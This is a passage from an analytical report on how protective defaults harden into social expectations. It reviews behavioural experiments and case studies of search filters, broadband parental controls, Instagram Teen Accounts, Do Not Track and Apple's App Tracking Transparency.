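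In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from people whose default was to give and the second from people whose default was to keep the money. The last column shows which beliefs could statistically account for the default's effect on giving.

| Charity | Participants | Donated | Expected others to donate | Thought others approve (1–7) | Beliefs that accounted for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
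| Anti-poverty | 177 | 35% / 20% | 50% / 38% | 5.01 / 4.16 | Both |
| Greenpeace | 150 | 23% / 11% | 41% / 33% | 4.43 / 4.08 (could be chance) | Neither |
| Anti-poverty, with the default box already ticked | 143 | 81% / 19% | 47% / 33% | 4.73 / 3.94 | Expected others to donate |

The 81% figure is probably a mistake. A gap of 81% to 19% in a sample of this size would give a chi-square (a statistic that grows as two groups differ more) of about 54, but Everett and colleagues report 19.4. The two percentages also add up to exactly 100, so they may be shares of all the donors, with 81% coming from the group whose default was to give. In that case, about 43% of that group and about 10% of the other group donated, which fits the reported statistic. The ticked box would still have had a large effect, but only a little more than half as large as the published percentages suggest.

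In all three studies, the default changed what people thought others would do. In two, it also clearly changed what they thought others approved of, but that belief accounted for giving in only one. In the study with the ticked box, participants also rated how strongly the researchers believed people should donate. The default raised this rating from 4.54 to 5.18, but the rating did not account for giving either. This does not fit well with the idea that people follow a default because they see it as a recommendation. Everett and colleagues suggest that a recommendation may have more influence when it comes from a government than when it comes from the designers of an online task.

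The order of the questions is also a problem. Participants had already chosen, so some may have decided that others would donate, or should, to make sense of their own choice. The statistics cannot show whether these beliefs came before the choice or after it.

In a fourth study, Everett and colleagues told 136 people about a fictional Swedish scheme that gave 5% of a person's income to charity. Some read that giving was the default, and others that it was an option. Participants then decided how much of a real bonus of up to a dollar to give away, and those who had read that giving was the default gave more. Neither ease nor endowment can explain the difference, because the bonus had no default. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people infer something more general from a default than what to do in one choice.

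A default can also change what an act means. Davidai, Gilovich and Ross (2012) asked people to compare organ donation with other good deeds. According to Everett and colleagues' summary, people in an opt-in country placed donation near leaving half one's wealth to charity, while people in an opt-out country placed it near letting others go ahead in a queue. This could help a default harden, because it is easier to demand a small courtesy than a great sacrifice. People may also think worse of someone who refuses a small courtesy, and give little credit to someone who agrees to it.

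In 2018, Björn Lindström and colleagues tested whether people treat what is common as right. In nine experiments, they varied how common generous and selfish behaviour was in a group. Participants rated both kinds of behaviour as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common than when rare. People may therefore come to accept a weak protection as readily as a strong one if most products have it.

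In five studies with 629 children and adults, published in 2016, Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian found that people tend to explain a common practice by the nature of the things involved (people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful), and that such explanations lead them to think the practice is good. Explanations based on history or accident give less support to that conclusion. An adult who remembers a company switching on a filter after a lawsuit can explain the filter by its history, but a teenager who has never used the product without it may assume that it is on because it needs to be.

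Güntürkün and colleagues measured the sense of obligation in two experiments on organ donation. In the first, 1,582 Germans read about either an opt-in system with 40% of people registered or an opt-out system with 99%. Those who read about opt-out felt more strongly that people ought to donate after death. The opt-in group averaged a little over four on the scale, and the opt-out group scored about a third of a point higher, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. But the default and the registration rate changed together, so either could have caused the difference.

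The second experiment partly separates them. Güntürkün and colleagues asked 1,225 people in Switzerland to imagine that the country had already adopted opt-out, and told some of them that the policy would not solve the organ shortage. This group expected registration to be about nine percentage points lower than the others did, yet their sense of obligation was the same. Perhaps people infer what they ought to do from the policy rather than from how many people comply. But nine points is a small difference, and news of a continuing shortage could have made donation seem more of a duty.

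There is also reason to be careful about applying these findings to software. As Steffel and colleagues point out, an overwhelming majority of Americans already view organ donation favourably, and most people think well of giving to charity. A default may therefore strengthen a moral view that people already hold. Everett and colleagues similarly suggest that their Greenpeace result was weaker because people may already have known that others care less about environmental charities, and relied on that knowledge instead of the default. Few people have any view on whether an AI agent should ask before it sends an email, so a default could influence them more, but they might see it only as how the product works and not as how it ought to work.

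### Whether people blame those who leave

The evidence for blame comes mainly from studies of what observers infer about a person. In *Exploiting asymmetric signals from choices through default selection*, Leong, Yin and McKenzie (2020) asked 225 students how much a friend who orders salad at a restaurant cares about healthy eating. Students' ratings of the first friend they read about averaged 6.27 on a nine-point scale if the default side dish was fries and 5.31 if it was salad, so switching from a default is a stronger signal than staying with it.

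People also expect others to judge them by whether they reject a default. When students imagined wanting to impress a friend with their healthy eating, 76% chose the restaurant where fries were the default, so that they could be seen refusing them, but 12% chose it when they imagined eating alone. In a game with real money, 157 observers each chose a partner from four kinds of player. 60% picked the one who had switched from a selfish default to a fair split, compared with the 25% expected if observers had no preference.

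If observers give people more credit for switching to a good option, they might also blame them more for switching to a bad one. Leong and colleagues found only partial support for this. In a scenario about grocery bags, participants who were using plastic were somewhat more likely to choose a shop where plastic was the default if an environmentally conscious friend was with them. But in the money game, players who took the selfish split were less likely to rely on a selfish default when others were watching (70%) than when they were not (85%). Leong and colleagues suggest that these players did not care how they looked to others. Observers did not say how much they blamed anyone in either case.

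Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025) found in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences* that rejecting a default does not always signal a stronger preference than accepting it. They showed 120 adults stories in which parents had marked either broccoli or chocolate as the default snack, and a child then chose one. Participants rated the child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more). Children who chose broccoli were rated 2.05 on average when it was the default and 1.43 when they had switched to it, so switching suggested a stronger liking. For children who chose chocolate, the average ratings were almost the same, at 3.87 when it was the default and 3.84 when they had switched to it. Participants already assumed that children like chocolate, so they learned nothing new when a child turned down broccoli.

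Protective defaults often keep people from something they plausibly want, such as faster answers or fewer refusals. An observer may conclude only that a person who switches off the protection has ordinary tastes. Drawing that conclusion is different from approving of the choice, and Liu and colleagues asked what the child liked, not whether the child had done wrong.

Ferguson and colleagues ran the game that most directly challenges the fourth premise. They put 213 people into anonymous groups of three for 22 rounds of simulated organ donation. Registered donors lost 0.4 points but improved the other players' chances of receiving an organ. The default was opt-out for half the rounds and opt-in for the other half. In some groups, players learned each other's decisions only when a round ended, while in others they saw during the round when someone changed status and could respond.

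Players who saw someone leave an opt-out scheme tended to follow. Ferguson and colleagues call this the "lone wolf" effect, and it was stronger than the tendency to follow someone who volunteered under opt-in. In groups whose members could see each other's moves, registration fell by about 12 percentage points after a switch from opt-in to opt-out, although the margin of error runs from almost no fall to 24 points. If leaving had attracted blame, players should have been less willing to leave when others could see them do it.

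But the game gave players little way to express blame. They could not complain to someone who left or punish them, and leaving saved money. Each player could change status only once per round, so under opt-out the only change a group could learn of was someone leaving. The result may apply better to companies than to users. Companies watch each other closely and can save money by dropping a protection, so if one drops it without penalty, others may follow. But companies, unlike these players, have customers, journalists and regulators who can object.

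### How quickly the effect of a default fades

A norm that rests only on a default may not last once the default is removed. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested this with 412 people who shared a resource in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player took between 1 and 30 tokens. If a player took *x* tokens and the whole group took *X*, the player earned *x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*), so each token was worth less as the group took more.

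The group earned the most when each player took about 11, which gave everyone 11 × (2.3 − 0.025 × 44) = 13.2 units. If one player took 23 while the others stayed at 11, that player earned 20.7 and the others earned 9.9 each. If all four took 23, nobody earned anything. For the first five rounds, some groups saw 11 already filled in as a pro-social default, some saw 23 as a self-serving default, and a control group saw no default. Players who saw a default could change it.

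Over those five rounds, players took an average of 15.1 tokens with the pro-social default, 15.9 with no default and 18.8 with the self-serving one. The pro-social default moved them about 16% of the way from the no-default average to the suggested number, and the self-serving default about 40%. The pro-social default had a detectable effect for only the first two or three rounds, depending on the analysis, while the self-serving default had one for all five. Once the defaults disappeared, the three groups took similar amounts.

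The two defaults also affected different people. Before the game, Montero-Porras and colleagues measured how generously each player divided money with a stranger. The self-serving default mainly led the more cooperative players to take more, while the pro-social default led the more selfish players to take less, but mostly in the early rounds.

Following the self-serving default was already profitable, whereas following the pro-social default meant giving up money every round while seeing how much the rest of the group had just taken. A safety default that slows users down or inconveniences them is more like the pro-social one. If they can also easily compare it with what others are doing, its influence may fade in the same way. But Montero-Porras and colleagues measured behaviour and did not ask what players thought others should take. A player might still have believed that 11 was the right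 amount while taking 17 because everyone else did.

### What a direct test with AI settings would look like

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single choices in other fields or hour-long laboratory games, but people live with software settings for years and often never look at them. None of these experiments tested whether people blame a company for leaving out a protection, which is the most important question for whether defaults harden into social expectations.

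A direct test could use a new setting on which few people have a view, and which is acceptably safe either way, such as whether an AI agent asks before it sends a routine email. Researchers would randomly vary three things independently of each other:

- whether the setting starts on, starts off, or requires an active choice;
- whether participants learn that the developer chose this arrangement, that an independent safety body did, or that a computer picked it at random;
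- whether they learn that about 20% or about 80% of an earlier group of users had the setting on (both figures could be true if the researchers recruited two earlier groups and gave them different defaults).

Half the participants would guess how many other people keep the setting on, and how many think companies ought to supply it that way, before they could change the setting themselves. The other half would guess after choosing, and comparing the two groups would show how much people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done. The researchers would pay for accurate guesses to discourage polite answers. Everyone would then judge a user who had turned the setting off and a company that sold the product without it, and could give up some of their payment to have a complaint sent to the company. With about 1,200 participants, the researchers could reliably detect an average difference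 as small as a fifth of a standard deviation between any two versions of one factor.

If people read the default as a recommendation, it should have less effect on their views of what companies ought to do when they know a computer picked it at random. If they infer what companies ought to do from common practice, their answers should follow the 20% or 80% figure however the setting was chosen. The default might also change their guesses about other users but not their judgment of the company. In that case it would have created an empirical expectation, that the protection is common, but not a normative one, that companies ought to provide it.

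The researchers would then let participants use the product for three months, remove the setting for a random half of them, and count how many complained or went looking for it.

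## Search filters and parental controls: from optional tool to baseline

Since the 1990s, companies have added filters and parental controls to televisions, search engines, broadband and social media. People have come to expect some of these protections and have ignored others.

### SafeSearch

Google has offered SafeSearch, a filter for sexually explicit results, since about 2000. Full filtering was optional, but for years the default was a middle setting that kept most explicit pictures out of image search and did not filter ordinary results. Google dropped that setting for American users in December 2012.

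Google made full filtering the default for teenagers in 2021. *Giving kids and teens a safer experience online* (Brooks, 2021) announced the company's changes for young users on 10 August. Axios (2021) reported that Google would turn SafeSearch on by default for existing users under 18 and for teenagers opening new accounts. Instagram had just changed its own policies for young users, and regulators around the world were examining how large technology companies affect children. Britain's code on designing online services for children took full effect three weeks later. Google may have been responding to regulators or to Instagram, and the timing fits both.

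In February 2023 Google extended a weaker protection to adults. 9to5Google's *Google Search will blur explicit images by default for everyone* (2023) describes a setting that blurs pornography, gore and graphic violence even for people who never turned SafeSearch on. According to Digital Watch's *Google implements default SafeSearch to blur explicit imagery in search results*, Google tells users when it activates the setting, and they can view a picture or switch the blurring off. Google now starts people on "Filter" if its systems indicate that they may be under 18, and on "Blur" otherwise, so an adult it mistakes for a teenager starts on "Filter".

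Australia then put search filters into law through a search engine code that took effect on 27 December 2025. Technology companies drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered it. Within six months, search engines must check or estimate account holders' ages where feasible and, for anyone who is probably a child, apply "tools and/or settings, like 'safe search' functionality" at the highest level by default, according to Biometric Update. Information Age reported that people who are not logged in face no age check, but search engines must blur pornographic and very violent images for them by default. The code also covers AI-generated search results, according to Telangana Today's *Search engines will soon start filtering adult content under new eSafety rules* (2025).

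These two requirements are very close to Google's existing defaults, a full filter for likely minors and blurring for everyone else. The legal text also uses the feature's name. Since the industry wrote the code, the most likely explanation is that companies offered their own defaults as the standard and the regulator accepted them.

The age check was the main addition, and it is what critics object to most. Digital Rights Watch's *The 'Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code' Explainer* (2026) argues that the code is unlikely to protect children, and that adults will have to log in and prove their age to turn off safe search. Google accepts government identification, a selfie or credit card details. The filter is still a default for adults, but turning it off can now require a document instead of a click, as opting out of organ donation came to in Chile.

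Britain's rules are stricter for children. Under Ofcom's codes, in force since July 2025, large search engines should filter out pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for users they believe to be children. They should not let those users turn off the filter, which used to be optional.

SafeSearch seems to have gone from common practice to legal duty without much of the public blame that marks the fourth step, as there is little sign that people ever blamed search engines for lacking a filter. Bing and DuckDuckGo also start adults on a moderate setting, so filtering was common before the law required it. The demand for a duty came mostly from regulators. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety registers three industry codes to protect children from pornography* argued that search engines are "often the windows to the internet for all of us".

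### British broadband and the one provider that switched filters on

British mobile networks adopted default filters before home broadband companies did, because a network can't easily tell whether an adult or a child is using a phone. Mobile UK's *House of Lords Communications Committee* (2017) dates these defaults to 2005. Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* traces the general approach to a 2004 code of practice but dates the first opt-out filters to around 2011. Customers generally have to prove that they are over 18 to remove the filters.

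Default filters took longer to reach home broadband and required the prime minister's intervention. In 2011 a government-commissioned review recommended that parents get an active choice about filters, with regulation to follow if companies refused. In July 2013 David Cameron announced that the four largest providers would preselect filters for new customers, so that anyone who clicked "next" would have them on. All four had complied by February 2014, according to Baroness Howe, a peer who campaigned for filters, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2016). They did so under a voluntary agreement rather than a statute.

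Most customers turned the offer down. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported figures for new customers in 2014 (given by Open Rights Group) and for all customers in 2015 (given in ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters*, 2015).

| Provider | New customers with a filter on, 2014 | All customers with a filter on, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
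| Virgin Media | 4% | 12% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |

Sky's figure rose because the company changed the default. In January 2015 it began emailing customers who had joined before its filter existed, and switched the filter on for those who did not reply. They could adjust it or turn it off when they first reached a blocked page. Sky (2015) reported in July that about 70% of these customers had kept it. Fewer than 5% had engaged when the company previously emailed people to ask whether they wanted the filter.

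Newspapers reported the 70% as a share of all Sky customers. ISPreview's *Do 7 out of 10 Sky Broadband Users Really Censor Adult Sites?* (2015) pointed out that the figure covered only homes that had not already made a choice, which are the homes most likely to leave a default alone. Some of them kept only the protection against malicious software. Sky (2015) later put the share using parental controls at 62%, compared with 5–10% at providers that asked customers to choose. The fairest comparison is between the figures for all customers, which are 30–40% at Sky and 6–14% elsewhere. The difference is still large, even though the companies faced the same political pressure and sold much the same service in the same market.

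Sky's explanation was that customers in a hurry ignore questions about filters or click them away. This fits the unanswered emails better than the sign-up screens, where, according to ISPreview, the box was already ticked "Yes". Anyone who clicked through without reading would have ended up with a filter, so most new customers must have unticked the box. They seem to have done so deliberately, though some may have been rejecting an unfamiliar extra rather than thinking about children.

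BT said that 36% of its households with children used parental controls, compared with 6% of its customers overall, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Fewer than a third of British households include a dependent child, so the 62% of Sky customers who had a filter probably included many without children at home. Some of these customers may not have known they had a filter, since Sky asked them to review it only when someone tried to open a blocked site.

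Sky made the filter the default for all new customers in July 2016. ITPro's *Sky will block porn and other adult content for new users* reported that the children's charity NSPCC had already welcomed the plan and said it was time for every provider to follow. Providers without the default now had to defend their approach. Virgin Media told a parliamentary inquiry that people have a better experience when they actively choose their settings. The inquiry's report, the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Growing up with the internet* (2017), noted that only Sky had filters on by default and recommended a law requiring every provider to do the same, while letting adults switch the filters off.

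By the definitions used here, default-on filtering reached the fourth step among charities and some legislators, but went no further. TalkTalk announced that it would activate filters by default, but told Open Rights Group in July 2017 that it made customers choose. Parliament did legislate on filters, but because European rules on net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic equally, had put their legality in doubt. It therefore specified in the Digital Economy Act 2017 that providers "may" restrict access in line with their terms of service. In Parallel Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill Debate* (2017), a minister presented the clause as a reassurance to providers. The Online Safety Act later introduced a duty to protect children from pornography, which required the sites themselves to check ages.

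Parents did not come to treat filters as an obligation either. Among parents of children aged 5 to 15, use of broadband filters rose from 21% in 2014 to 26% in 2015 and 37% in 2017 (the last figure is from ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs*, 2017). ISPreview's *Over Half of UK Parents Aware of Network-Level ISP Content Filters* (2019) puts it at about a third by January 2019. In 2015, around half of the parents without filters said they preferred to talk to their children or supervise them in other ways, and four in ten said they trusted their child to be sensible. They seemed comfortable giving these reasons and did not offer the excuses people usually make when they expect disapproval.

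### What the filters blocked and whom they protected

*An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters* (Rowe and King, 2015) compared what providers blocked with the categories they said they blocked. Depending on the network, filters wrongly blocked between 2% and 6% of tested addresses and missed between 30% and 82%. King worked for Open Rights Group, which opposes such filters, but the comparison relied on the providers' own descriptions.

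Even a filter with a low error rate can block sites that people badly need. Open Rights Group tested about 9,000 Scottish charity websites and found around 50 blocked by at least one provider, including a service for young women who had survived rape or sexual abuse. It also found that filters across Britain had blocked at least 59 sites offering support over domestic violence or sexual abuse. Providers pointed to how few complaints they received. But the owner of a small website rarely finds out that a filter blocks it, and a teenager who cannot open an advice page is unlikely to complain to the provider. The harm done by a default filter is hard to see, which makes it easier for people to demand one.

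The evidence that filters protected children is weak. Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), first analysed interviews from 2010 with 13,176 pairs of parents and children, nearly all in European Union countries. Of the children whose parents used filters, 16% had seen sexual material online in the past year, compared with 23% of the others. At those rates, about 15 households would need to use a filter to prevent one child from seeing such material. Some of the gap probably reflects age rather than filtering, because parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and older children see far more sexual material whatever their parents do.

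Przybylski and Nash then surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, with a parent of each, after registering their analysis in advance. About 39% had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents used a filter. Teenagers in homes with filters were more likely to have seen violent pornography, at 14% compared with 7%. Parents may have installed filters because they were already worried, and the survey cannot show which came first.

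They concluded that filters were "entirely ineffective", which goes further than the data allow. The British results do rule out their target of one child protected for every ten households, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop in exposure of up to about six percentage points. The survey also left out younger children, who are less likely to get around a filter and more likely to be exposed by accident. And it relied on parents knowing whether they had a filter, which is a bigger problem when a provider has switched one on without being asked.

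An earlier study by the same two researchers had also found no convincing evidence of protection. It appeared in the same month as the House of Lords report that recommended making filters the default. The campaign for default filters relied on worry about pornography and on Sky's uptake figures, neither of which depended on whether the filters worked.

### The V-chip

In the United States, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required television manufacturers to include a V-chip, which blocks programmes according to their age rating. From January 2000 every new set with a screen of at least 13 inches had one, but parents had to find the right menu, pick a rating and set a code before it blocked anything.

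The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, surveyed American parents in 2004 and found that 15% had ever used a V-chip. Another 20% knew they had one but had not used it, 39% had bought a television since 2000 but did not think it contained a V-chip, and the remaining 26% had not bought a new television. In 2007 the share who had used one was 16%. Use was low even though 60% of the parents surveyed in 2004 said they were very concerned about how much sexual content children saw on television.

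The law made the V-chip compulsory but left the protection optional, as a switch in a menu. Manufacturers met the legal requirement by installing the chip, so parents had no reason to blame one brand and praise another. Hardly any parent knew another family that used it. Turning the V-chip on by default might have changed this, but it would have blocked programmes for millions of viewers without children, who would have complained.

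### Instagram: supervision and Teen Accounts

Parental supervision tools on social media repeated much of the V-chip's history. From 2022, parents could link their Instagram account to a teenager's if both agreed, which let them see whom the teenager followed and set time limits. The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had supervision switched on by the end of 2022. On Snapchat the share was about 2%. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenage accounts were linked to a parent's, out of roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States.

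In September 2024 Instagram began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts automatically. These accounts are private, limit who can send messages, limit sensitive material and silence notifications at night. Meta, Instagram's owner, said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions.

The contrast between under 10% and 97% exaggerates what the default achieved. Teen Accounts are close to a fixed rule for a 14-year-old, who can loosen the restrictions only with a parent's agreement. For a parent to agree, the family must first set up supervision, which few families had wanted. Users aged 16 and 17 can change the settings themselves, so their choices would be far more informative, but Meta left them out of its headline figure. It also could not count teenagers who had given Instagram an adult's date of birth.

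Meta's figure of 97% also doesn't show that the settings work, because it measures only how many teenagers kept them. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, academics at New York University and Northeastern University, and several campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for young people. Eight worked as Meta had described, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. The list included features that Meta had announced before Teen Accounts, and campaigners did some of the grading, so 30 out of 47 is not the failure rate of the new default.

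Public opinion seems to favour restrictions of this kind. In a 2026 Savanta survey for the British government, 89% of parents and 84% of young people supported daily limits on apps, overnight restrictions or both. The survey was part of a debate about banning children from social media, so it cannot show that Instagram's defaults produced this support. Savanta also did not ask whether people would blame a company that left the restrictions out. Australia has gone beyond defaults and since December 2025 has required the main social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts.

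### Where the expectations came from

| Protection | If nobody acts | Who pressed for it | How far it hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | Off | Congress | The device is compulsory; the protection stayed optional |
| Supervision on Instagram | Off | Parents' groups, Congress | Optional tool |
| British broadband filters | On at Sky; other large providers ask | The Prime Minister, charities, newspapers | Charities and some peers expected it; no law required it |
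| SafeSearch | On for likely minors, blurring for others | Regulators | Legal duty in Australia and, for children, in Britain |
| Teen Accounts | On | Senators, state prosecutors, parents' groups | Common practice, with signs of expectation |

None of the protections that users had to find and turn on became an expectation, even where the law required the tool and parents were worried. Being on by default therefore seems close to necessary, but the example of Sky's rivals shows that it was not sufficient.

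The difference between the cases seems to be who has to put up with the protection. A broadband filter covers a whole household, so switching it on for everyone inconveniences millions of adults without children, and providers that compete for those adults have a reason not to do it. Search engines and social networks can apply the stricter setting only to young users. Blurring does apply to adults, but they can usually remove it with one click. Five cases are too few to prove this explanation, but if it is right, defaults tied to an age category should harden faster than defaults that cover everybody. It would also explain why lawmakers who adopt age-based defaults soon want better age checks.

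Political pressure preceded the default in nearly every case, so the default cannot have been the original cause of the expectation. Instagram is the clearest example. A former employee leaked internal research on teenagers' wellbeing in 2021, dozens of American states sued Meta in October 2023, senators questioned its chief executive in January 2024, and the Senate passed a children's online safety bill that July. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts seven weeks later. The leak, the lawsuits, the prospect of a law and the default came too close together for anyone to measure their separate effects. Other companies had also acted earlier. TikTok, for example, made the accounts of under-16s private by default in January 2021.

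All four large British providers faced the same pressure from the prime minister and newspapers, so Sky's default probably explains most of the difference in uptake between it and the others. The default is less clearly the cause of the expectation that filters should be on by default, because campaigners had been asking for this for years before Sky did it, and Sky said it was trying to meet the prime minister's objective.

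Sky's default gave the campaigners a working example, which they had lacked. Sky could report that only 27 customers had phoned for help during the change, so rivals could hardly argue that a similar change would overwhelm them. In Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Debate* (2016), a peer quoted Ofcom's verdict on Sky's figures: "Default-on does drive take-up. It is as simple as that." Three months later, the House of Lords committee cited Sky's higher usage in the passage leading up to its call for a legal requirement.

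## Privacy and tracking settings: when a default counts as a choice

A search filter hides the same pictures whether or not anyone chose to turn it on. But many privacy settings only send a request to another company, which can argue that the user never really made the request. Advertisers made this argument in 2012, in a dispute over the Do Not Track browser signal.

### Do Not Track

When a browser requests a page, it sends the website a few lines of technical information. Around 2011, browser makers added a line that let people ask advertising companies not to record their visits across different sites. The signal could not block tracking, so it worked only if websites agreed to obey it. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, was still negotiating what websites would have to do to comply.

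In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objected that the signal should express "an individual user's desire", according to Creative Bloq's *IE diverges regarding Do Not Track*, and the draft standard prohibited browser makers from turning it on by default. Microsoft seemed to back down, then chose a compromise. In August Lynch (2012), the company's chief privacy officer, explained that Windows 8 would turn the signal on for people who accepted "Express Settings" during setup, and that people who chose "Customize" could turn it off.

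In September 2012 Roy Fielding, a co-founder of the Apache web server who had helped write the Do Not Track standard, released a patch that made Apache ignore the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. About 60% of websites ran on Apache, according to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012). IAPP's *Web software to ignore DNT by default setting* (2012) quotes Fielding's reason: the signal protects nobody "unless the recipients believe it was set by a real human being".

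The advertising industry took the same position. The Association of National Advertisers wrote to Microsoft's chief executive asking for the Do Not Track default to be reversed, arguing that it would harm consumers and undermine the industry's self-regulation (main points in ANA, 2012). The Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs that self-regulation, then told its members that they need not honour a signal that a browser had set automatically. Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reported that the Alliance would still expect them to honour a signal that a user had opted into. Two members of Congress accused the Alliance of putting "profits over privacy", according to The Next Web's *US Congress' Privacy Caucus says DAA's anti-'Do Not Track' stance* (2012).

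In April 2015, Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default (Microsoft, 2015). By then the draft standard required the signal to reflect "a deliberate choice by the user", and Microsoft feared that websites would use its default as a reason to ignore the signal. According to Cloud Four, a web design company, few website owners ever adopted Do Not Track, even after the change, and the working group disbanded in 2019.

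### Did the advertisers have a point?

The case for ignoring Microsoft's signal runs as follows:

1. A website should respect the signal because it reports what the user wants.
2. When a browser maker has switched the signal on, it does not report what the user wants.
3. The website may therefore ignore the signal and go on tracking.

The second step is mostly right, though Microsoft's setup screen did give people some notice. MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?* notes that many observers thought the browser complied with the standard. The third step fails because the lack of a stated preference does not make tracking acceptable. People whose browsers sent no signal had not agreed to tracking either. Fielding maintained that the signal existed only "to express a non-default option", but that assumes tracking should be the default, which was the question in dispute.

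The earlier arithmetic shows how even the two positions are. Suppose again that 90% of people never change the setting and that 30% of the rest want the protection.

| Default | Users who send the signal | Share of them who chose to | Users who send no signal | Share of them who chose not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| On | 93% | 3% | 7% | 100% |

A website learns little about users who leave the Do Not Track signal at its default, but those who turn it on show that they object to tracking, and those who turn it off show that they are willing. Internet Explorer 10 had the signal on by default, so a company that cared only about real choices could have tracked just the users who turned it off. Advertisers would then have been unable to track most of the browser's users.

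There were better objections to Microsoft's default. SmartCompany, an Australian business site, explained that Do Not Track relied on an honour system, and that its supporters hoped websites would comply because few people would turn it on. By making the signal common, Microsoft's default undermined that reason to comply and made the signal easier to ignore. It also hurt people who did care about privacy, because websites could no longer tell a deliberate request from one sent by someone who had clicked through a setup screen, and Fielding's patch ignored both.

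Fielding's patch had the same defect as Microsoft's default. Anyone who installed Apache and left its configuration alone would ignore the signal without deciding to. On the working group's mailing list, a participant argued that ignoring Internet Explorer 10 should be a "deliberate" choice by the website's operator. Fielding (2012) replied that the risk came from operators who claimed to comply without understanding what that meant, not from Apache's default.

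### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, a way to ask people about tracking that did not depend on advertisers' goodwill. An iPhone app that wants to follow someone across other companies' apps and websites must first show a prompt that lets them allow or refuse tracking. Until the user allows it, Apple withholds the advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from opt-out to opt-in tracking. People can also stop all apps from asking. The prompt therefore combines an active choice with a protective default.

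Most people refused tracking at first. Adjust, a company that measures mobile advertising, put the share who agreed at 16% in May 2021 and 25% the following year, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. The figure had reached 38% by the first quarter of 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report*. AppsFlyer, a competitor of Adjust, reported much higher rates in 2025, at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK.

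None of these figures is the share of all iPhone owners who accept tracking. Adjust counts only users who saw the prompt, which leaves out people who have blocked all such requests and are probably the most opposed. Apps also choose when to ask, and many first show their own screen to persuade users to accept. Adjust says better prompts and greater familiarity are likely reasons for the rise, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people like tracking more. Still, most people in Adjust's data refused when asked. Microsoft may have guessed correctly what its users wanted, even though its signal was poor evidence of it.

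Some tracking continued after users refused it. Apple can withhold its own identifier by technical means, but it has to rely on rules to stop other tracking methods. In a 2022 study, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. They found that the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and that a few worked out an identifier from a device's characteristics, which Apple forbids.

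The cost to businesses was uneven. University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* describes losses among small online retailers, and France's competition authority used the underlying study to reject Apple's claim that advertisers had not suffered. But free apps mostly stayed free. A study by Reinhold Kesler found that the change made apps only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

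Competition authorities objected to how Apple asks users for permission to track them. Apple does not show the tracking prompt for its own personalised advertising, because that advertising uses only data from Apple's services. It asks for permission on a different screen instead. In a preliminary assessment, Germany's Bundeskartellamt said that the prompt for other companies' apps steered people towards refusing, while Apple's own steered them towards agreeing. It pointed to a warning hand symbol, the order of the answers, and the use of "tracking" in one prompt and "personalised advertising" in the other. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it about €99 million that December. Both objected that other companies had to ask for consent twice, once under Apple's rules and once under data protection law.

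The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a formal finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple denied breaking the law but agreed to remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and to let app publishers use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. The commitments last seven years and apply only to users in Germany. Apple had four months from receiving the decision to carry them out, which puts the deadline around mid-December 2026.

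ZAW (2026), the German advertising federation, welcomed the decision as confirmation of its main complaint. *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (Reuter, 2026) argued that the decision weakens a clear warning at users' expense. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was to ensure a free and informed choice, not to increase consent.

The objection to unequal treatment is sound, but Apple could also have met it by making its own prompt equally blunt. "Tracking" is an accurate word for following someone across unrelated apps, and removing it probably won't leave people better informed. Regulators have in effect accepted that an active choice can steer people almost as much as a default does.

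### A signal with the law behind it

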